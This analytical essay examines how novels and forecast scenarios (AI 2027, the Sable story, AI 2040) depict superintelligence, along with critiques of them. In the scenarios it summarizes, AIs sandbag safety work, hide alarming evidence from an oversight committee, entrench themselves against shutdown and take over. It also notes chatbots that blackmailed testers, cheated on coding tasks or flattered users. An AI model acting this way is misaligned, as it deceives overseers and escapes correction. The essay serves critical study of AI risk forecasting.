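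KataGo is only a partial model for such a mind because it can only play Go. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expect systems that do open-ended, real-world tasks to be harder to protect than Go programs, and note that image-recognition programs and language models also fail badly on inputs chosen to mislead them. These failures are evidence of uneven ability in systems like today's, but weaker evidence about a mind that could look for its own blind spots.

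Fictional AIs often have the wrong mix of strengths and weaknesses. Data can help to run a starship, but he struggles with jokes and can't use contractions. The chatbots of 2026 use contractions easily and can explain most jokes. Writers gave machines the weaknesses that seemed natural for a cold, logical calculator, but these were a poor guide to where real systems fail.

An author who wants a superior mind to blunder can introduce its weakness early, as Dan Wells did with the advertisements in *Bluescreen*. For example, a character might discover in the third chapter that the AI misreads one rare kind of radar image, and a technician might explain that nobody can retrain it during the war. When a small fleet slips past the AI in the last chapter, readers already know why it missed something a cadet would have seen. If the AI has working radar and no known weakness, it misses the fleet because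 the plot requires the humans to win.

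## Superintelligence in forecasts written as stories

If a novelist's superintelligence overlooks an obvious fleet, the scene is bad. A similar mistake matters more in a scenario, a narrative of a possible future offered as a forecast or an argument, because readers may rely on it when they decide what to fear or which laws to support. The author decides who wins in a scenario, as in a novel, so an AI's victory there is not evidence about what real AIs would do, and neither is Ultron's defeat by superheroes.

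Detail adds to the problem because it makes a story easier to imagine but can only make it less likely to come true as told. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

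Readers of a scenario therefore have to judge the path and the outcome separately, since a probable outcome can come about through many different chains of events, each of them improbable. Two well-known scenarios from 2025 treat the path very differently, though both follow an AI past the human level, where their writers can't work out its best moves.

### Asking what happens next

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over its research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and then asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and wrote another the same way. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises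 and got comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Writing a forecast one period at a time makes authors notice how developments affect each other. In the story, once OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research 50% faster, a rival that stole it could get nearly the same speedup, so the company needs far better security. A forecaster who predicted AI progress and espionage separately might have missed that.

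The method also has a flaw, which Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, explains in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Suppose each month has a 3 per cent chance of a very strange event. An author who always writes down the most likely next event will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over five years is about 84 per cent and the expected number is nearly two. The resulting story is therefore unusually quiet. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, though critics could then have pointed out that each one was unlikely.

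The probability of the whole path also shrinks quickly. If a story has twelve turning points and the authors choose an event with a 60 per cent chance at each, the sequence has about a 0.2 per cent chance. Lifland accepts this. The team tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as the timing and how far governments get involved, then filled in details they knew to be improbable. For example, they had to give their AIs a particular set of goals, and he recalls that they thought the set they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

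The date in the title was less firm than it looks. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's median moved later still while they were writing. The story format made the date harder to revise. Changing the computing figures was easy, but Lifland says that moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so they made few changes of that kind.

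AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 the AIs control almost everything and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to stop, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

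The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They stress that neither ending is a recommendation. Lifland says they feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which making the AIs safe took much longer than two or three months, but couldn't find a version that seemed realistic.

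### What readers see of Agent-4 and Agent-5

OpenBrain's AIs overtake the best human coders in March 2027, and by December they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, so a year passes inside their collective every week. Even a single copy running at human speed is a better AI researcher than any person. The numbers convey speed superintelligence well, but the story has to support its claim about the quality of the AIs' thinking with what they achieve.

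Readers learn what the AIs want and, in outline, what they do. Agent-4 sets out to build a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. That successor, Agent-5, wins the committee's trust because it knows what evidence would alarm the members and makes sure they never see any, but the story doesn't show how it does this. Officials find Agent-5's advice extremely compelling, but none of the advice appears, just as Ted Chiang's Greco unifies physics without telling the reader how. The story also shares several of the devices that novelists use to keep a superior mind out of view, including bystanders who can no longer follow it, such as the OpenBrain researchers who sit and watch the performance figures rise.

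Another reason for the silence is that the AIs stop thinking in words. In March 2027 they start to pass long lists of numbers back through their own networks, a method called "neuralese". AI 2027 predicts this on technical grounds, because one of these lists can carry over a thousand times more information than a single token of text, though a novelist might have invented it to avoid writing the AIs' thoughts. It adds that if AIs are still reasoning in readable English when they automate research, people will notice bad goals much more easily, and that a story based on this assumption would be more optimistic.

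Agent-4 also makes a mistake that readers can understand. The weaker Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. By the consistency test, a reader could ask why a mind better than any human at AI research didn't foresee this. The team thought it very plausible that a real AI in Agent-4's position would escape detection. In their version, the committee has something to vote on only because people get a warning.

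Just before the two endings, a note in *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such AIs to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. The team therefore accept Vinge's principle, but they still publish a sequence of moves. They argue that the project would have lost much of its value if they had ended with an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win. Having to be concrete gave them a better idea of which events might matter. They call the whole task impossible and compare it to predicting a third world war, but point out that the US military still games out a conflict over Taiwan.

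This argument supports writing the story but gives little reason to believe its later chapters. A staff officer who has played through ten versions of a war may be better prepared for an eleventh, even if none of the ten resembled it.

### Grading the year 2025

A scenario with dates and figures has one clear advantage over a novel because people can check it. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. The AI Futures Project produced the scenario, so Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own work, though they published every quantitative prediction and its result. The table gives a few of the comparisons.

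| Subject | Predicted for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date by which the leading company was worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and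 mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

All these grades concern a time before superintelligence. The team warned in the scenario that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because they could get most of it by extending existing trends. A good grade for 2025 is evidence that they extend trends well. Similarly, someone who correctly forecasts how much a chess program's rating will rise next year has shown skill, but hasn't predicted any of the program's moves.

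### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares depend much less on a particular sequence of events. One of the three parts of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is a story about an AI called Sable that causes human extinction. On the companion site, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* says that they hope so, but only if people use the extra time to change course. They write that defending the whole world against every foreseeable line of attack would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and that it almost surely wouldn't work.

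They then suggest a few other ways the AI might proceed if people closed off the ones in the story, and add that it would perhaps most likely find one that nobody can anticipate today. So they don't expect a real superintelligence to follow Sable's path, and a critic who finds a hole in Sable's plan hasn't refuted them.

An author in this position can also offer several plans instead of one, and say that one of them works without saying which. If an AI has five independent plans, each with only a 20 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed about 67 per cent of the time. A reader can therefore expect each plan to fail and still expect the AI to win.

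The calculation holds only if the plans are independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody notices the AI early and switches it off, which would end all five plans. If each plan still has a 20 per cent chance overall, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46 per cent. Adding more plans cannot raise it above 50 per cent. An author who lists several plans should therefore explain why the same event wouldn't defeat them all.

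Unlike the other entries on the list, a plan that nobody can anticipate gives readers nothing to examine, so it doesn't strengthen the case for expecting the AI to win. Readers will believe in it only if they already have another reason to think the AI would succeed.

### A human plan as a minimum

A plan in a story can support a forecast even if no real AI would ever use it. The argument runs as follows:

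1. A person thinks of a plan that would give an agent with certain resources a reasonable chance of reaching a certain goal.
2. A smarter agent with the same resources and the same goal could carry out that plan.
3. It would choose a different plan only if it judged the other one better, and it judges plans better than the person does.
4. So its chance of success is at least as high as the person's plan would give it.

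The human plan is then a lower bound, so the author doesn't have to predict or match the superior mind's moves. If an ordinary chess player can see a way to win from some position, a grandmaster will presumably win from it too, perhaps in a way the ordinary player would never have found. The companion site's test for Ultron's plan relies on the same idea.

The forecast depends on whether the invented plan is sound, not just on whether it succeeds in the story. If the plan has twenty steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that they all work is about 12 per cent. That is a serious risk, but far from the certain victory in the story. The agent's overall chance of success may be much higher, because a clever agent changes its plan when a step fails, but the story as written doesn't establish that.

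Authors can partly test a plan by letting people argue against it. In a tabletop exercise, one person can play the AI while others play governments. If the AI player succeeds, a human plan has overcome human resistance, which is the kind of evidence that would support the argument. But someone still has to decide whether each move works, and that person may be wrong in the same way as the author.

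The plan must also be one that a person could carry out. In the race ending, Agent-5 gains power partly because it is better at office politics than any group of humans, so this part of the story can't serve as a lower bound. It depends on the assumptions that superhuman ability extends to politics and that such ability brings political success. To give a lower bound, the story would have to show that a hard-working, ordinarily clever person with Agent-5's access and speed could also have won over the committee.

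Even a sound plan doesn't quite guarantee that a smarter agent would do as well, because the agent might have a blind spot, as KataGo did. This is a small exception that affects one plan in an unusual situation, but it would matter more if the author's entire case depended on that plan.

Lifland's team couldn't write a realistic story in which people took a long time to make AI safe and still succeeded. The team may have missed a way to do it, but their failure is some evidence that people wouldn't succeed, because people would have to find and follow such a route themselves, at least until they had AIs they could trust to help.

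### Stories that nothing could refute

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares argue through parables and a long piece of fiction without clearly laying out their premises. They argue that nobody can in practice test a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence, so they ask for one that also makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. All three have a stake in the debate because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI.

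Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the book's account of what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce AIs with strange preferences that a friendly manner can hide, and they regard an AI's claim to be friendly as very weak evidence that it is. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but no one should believe so without some specific sign of it.

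The companion site does offer evidence from existing systems, including chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered their users. The critics answer that these are all human vices, so they fit a theory of humanlike drives better than one of alien drives. They may be right, but their answer shows that the two sides can argue about evidence from weaker systems. The theory is therefore easier to test than the title of their essay suggests, though it lacks a clear statement, made in advance, of which behaviour would count against it.

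Someone defending the Sable story could argue from Vingean uncertainty that people can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. For example, someone can predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur without predicting its moves, and one game can test that prediction. This answers the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares are vague about how a superintelligence would win.

The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't answer the complaint about motives. Observers can predict Deep Blue's victory only because they know its goal is to win, and Barnett and colleagues dispute what a future superintelligence's goals would be. A test of the prediction would also come too late to be useful, because everyone will be dead if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

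### Intelligence and friction

In 2023, before either scenario appeared, Adam Elkus attacked stories of this type in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in *The New Atlantis*. In one of them, an AI with no body takes over the world by persuading, bribing and blackmailing people over the internet. Elkus complains that such stories treat intelligence as a power in itself, when people have to turn it into power, often painfully. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction. Information turns out to be false, equipment breaks down, and other people don't do what the planner needs.

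Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it almost alone and depended on reports from subordinates, who had good reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. He observes that in the doom stories, human greed and foolishness only ever help the machine.

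This is convincing as criticism of fiction. An author who gives the humans every weakness and the machine none makes plotting easy for herself. Elkus grants that his objections don't decisively refute the forecasts. He suggests a better story, a black comedy in which an AI simulates its conquest of humanity, finds people too exasperating to be worth ruling, and decides to buy a social media company instead. That would be fun to read, but the machine's failure would be as much an author's choice as Sable's victory is.

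Another possible reply to Elkus is that friction changes the path more than the outcome. The friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport may run into roadworks, take a different street and still get there on time. A very intelligent planner would expect false reports and broken equipment and allow for them. Putin's difficulty was partly that his informants had their own interests. An AI that used copies of itself to gather information would have less of this problem, though it would still need people to do physical work.

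This reply assumes that enough skill can overcome the friction, but some friction is just luck. If the better player wins half the rounds of a contest and a coin toss settles the other half, even a perfect player would win only 75 per cent of the rounds, and would win three in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. Elkus's examples show that clever humans often fail to control other people, but they don't show how much of that failure comes from bad luck rather than from not being clever enough. The case against the doom stories is strong if most of the failure was bad luck that a better planner could not have avoided, and weak otherwise.

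His charge fits *AI 2027* only in part. When OpenBrain gains the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the world's best coder, each working at 30 times human speed, its research goes only four times as fast, because other parts of the work hold it back. New medicines still have to wait for regulators' approval. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt an open coup in 2027 but decides that people might still turn it off, so it spends more than two years making itself indispensable. Politics slows the AI much less. Officials nearly always come to trust it, and the few who remain suspicious achieve nothing.

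### How far the chess comparison goes

The comparison with chess is a good reason to doubt predictions of the path a superintelligence would take, since its moves in world politics would be even harder to predict than Deep Blue's. Using the comparison to predict the outcome is harder to justify, because a forecaster who expects Deep Blue to win knows several things that nobody knows about a future superintelligence.

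| What the forecaster needs to know | Deep Blue against an amateur | A superintelligence against humanity |
|---|---|---|
| What the stronger side wants | To win | Unknown and disputed |
| How much stronger it is | Results of earlier games | No earlier contests of this kind |
| What each side starts with | Equal forces | People begin with nearly all the physical power |
| How the contest can end | A win, a loss or a draw | Many other ways, including a bargain |

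Elkus and Barnett and colleagues each reject an assumption behind the chess comparison, though neither mentions chess. Elkus doubts that being cleverer makes up for having to act through other people. In chess terms, he thinks the AI starts with too few pieces. However well Deep Blue plays, it can't beat an amateur who has all his pieces if it has only its king.

In the race ending, governments and companies give the AIs more and more responsibility, and the AIs direct the building of factories and robots until they can survive without human help. They attack only when they are almost certain to succeed. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the result overdetermined by then, meaning that any of several methods would be enough. If so, it matters little which method the story uses. The important claim is that people would already have handed over so much control to AIs they don't understand.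 Readers can judge that claim without imagining a superior mind, since it is about how people behave.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there would be one decisive game. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. People would notice problems and correct them, as they have with cars, aircraft and earlier chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all this practice happens before an AI is able to win, and that the methods must then work on the first attempt once it is. An amateur who has beaten a series of steadily stronger programs has learned something, but whether it helps against the next program depends on how much stronger that one is. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI will improve.

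### Holding the machines at human level

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, mostly avoids the problem. Published in July 2026, it recommends what governments should do, and the team says plainly that it isn't a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's computing centres and jointly raise the limit on how capable AIs can be. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

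Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Millions or billions of these AIs then spend years on medicine, economics and the problem of making stronger AIs safe. Like Vinge's zones or the ban on thinking machines in *Dune*, the treaty keeps each mind in the main part of the story within a range people can imagine, though a billion geniuses working together might still do things nobody foresaw.

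What superintelligence does after 2040 appears in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Alexander, the team worried that policymakers in Washington would find the auctions dividing up the galaxies too strange to read about. The team were evidently willing to describe the world after the singularity in some detail, whereas a novelist might have moved this material because, as Vinge argued, nobody can know what such minds would do.

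Alexander also reports that Kokotajlo sees the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would lead to a future at least as good. This is the lower-bound argument again, with governments in place of the AI. If a small group of people can devise a tolerable plan, then governments, with far more resources, should be able to match or improve on it. The argument again depends on the plan being sound, and the plan has some help in the story because the United States makes only good decisions. But the team required every other country to behave realistically, including by trying to cheat.

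A reader who commented on the announcement thought American politics was the weak point. He argued that once voters feared the AI companies, presidential candidates would compete to offer the most drastic remedy, and the government might take the companies over. Some familiarity with elections was enough to raise this objection without any insight into superhuman minds.

Other forecasters write several stories. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* starts from two questions, whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or gradually and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones control it. Each of its five scenarios has two endings, for ten in all. Readers are less likely to mistake one of ten endings for a prophecy. But the real outcome could be missing from all ten if it depends on a strategy that no human would think of.
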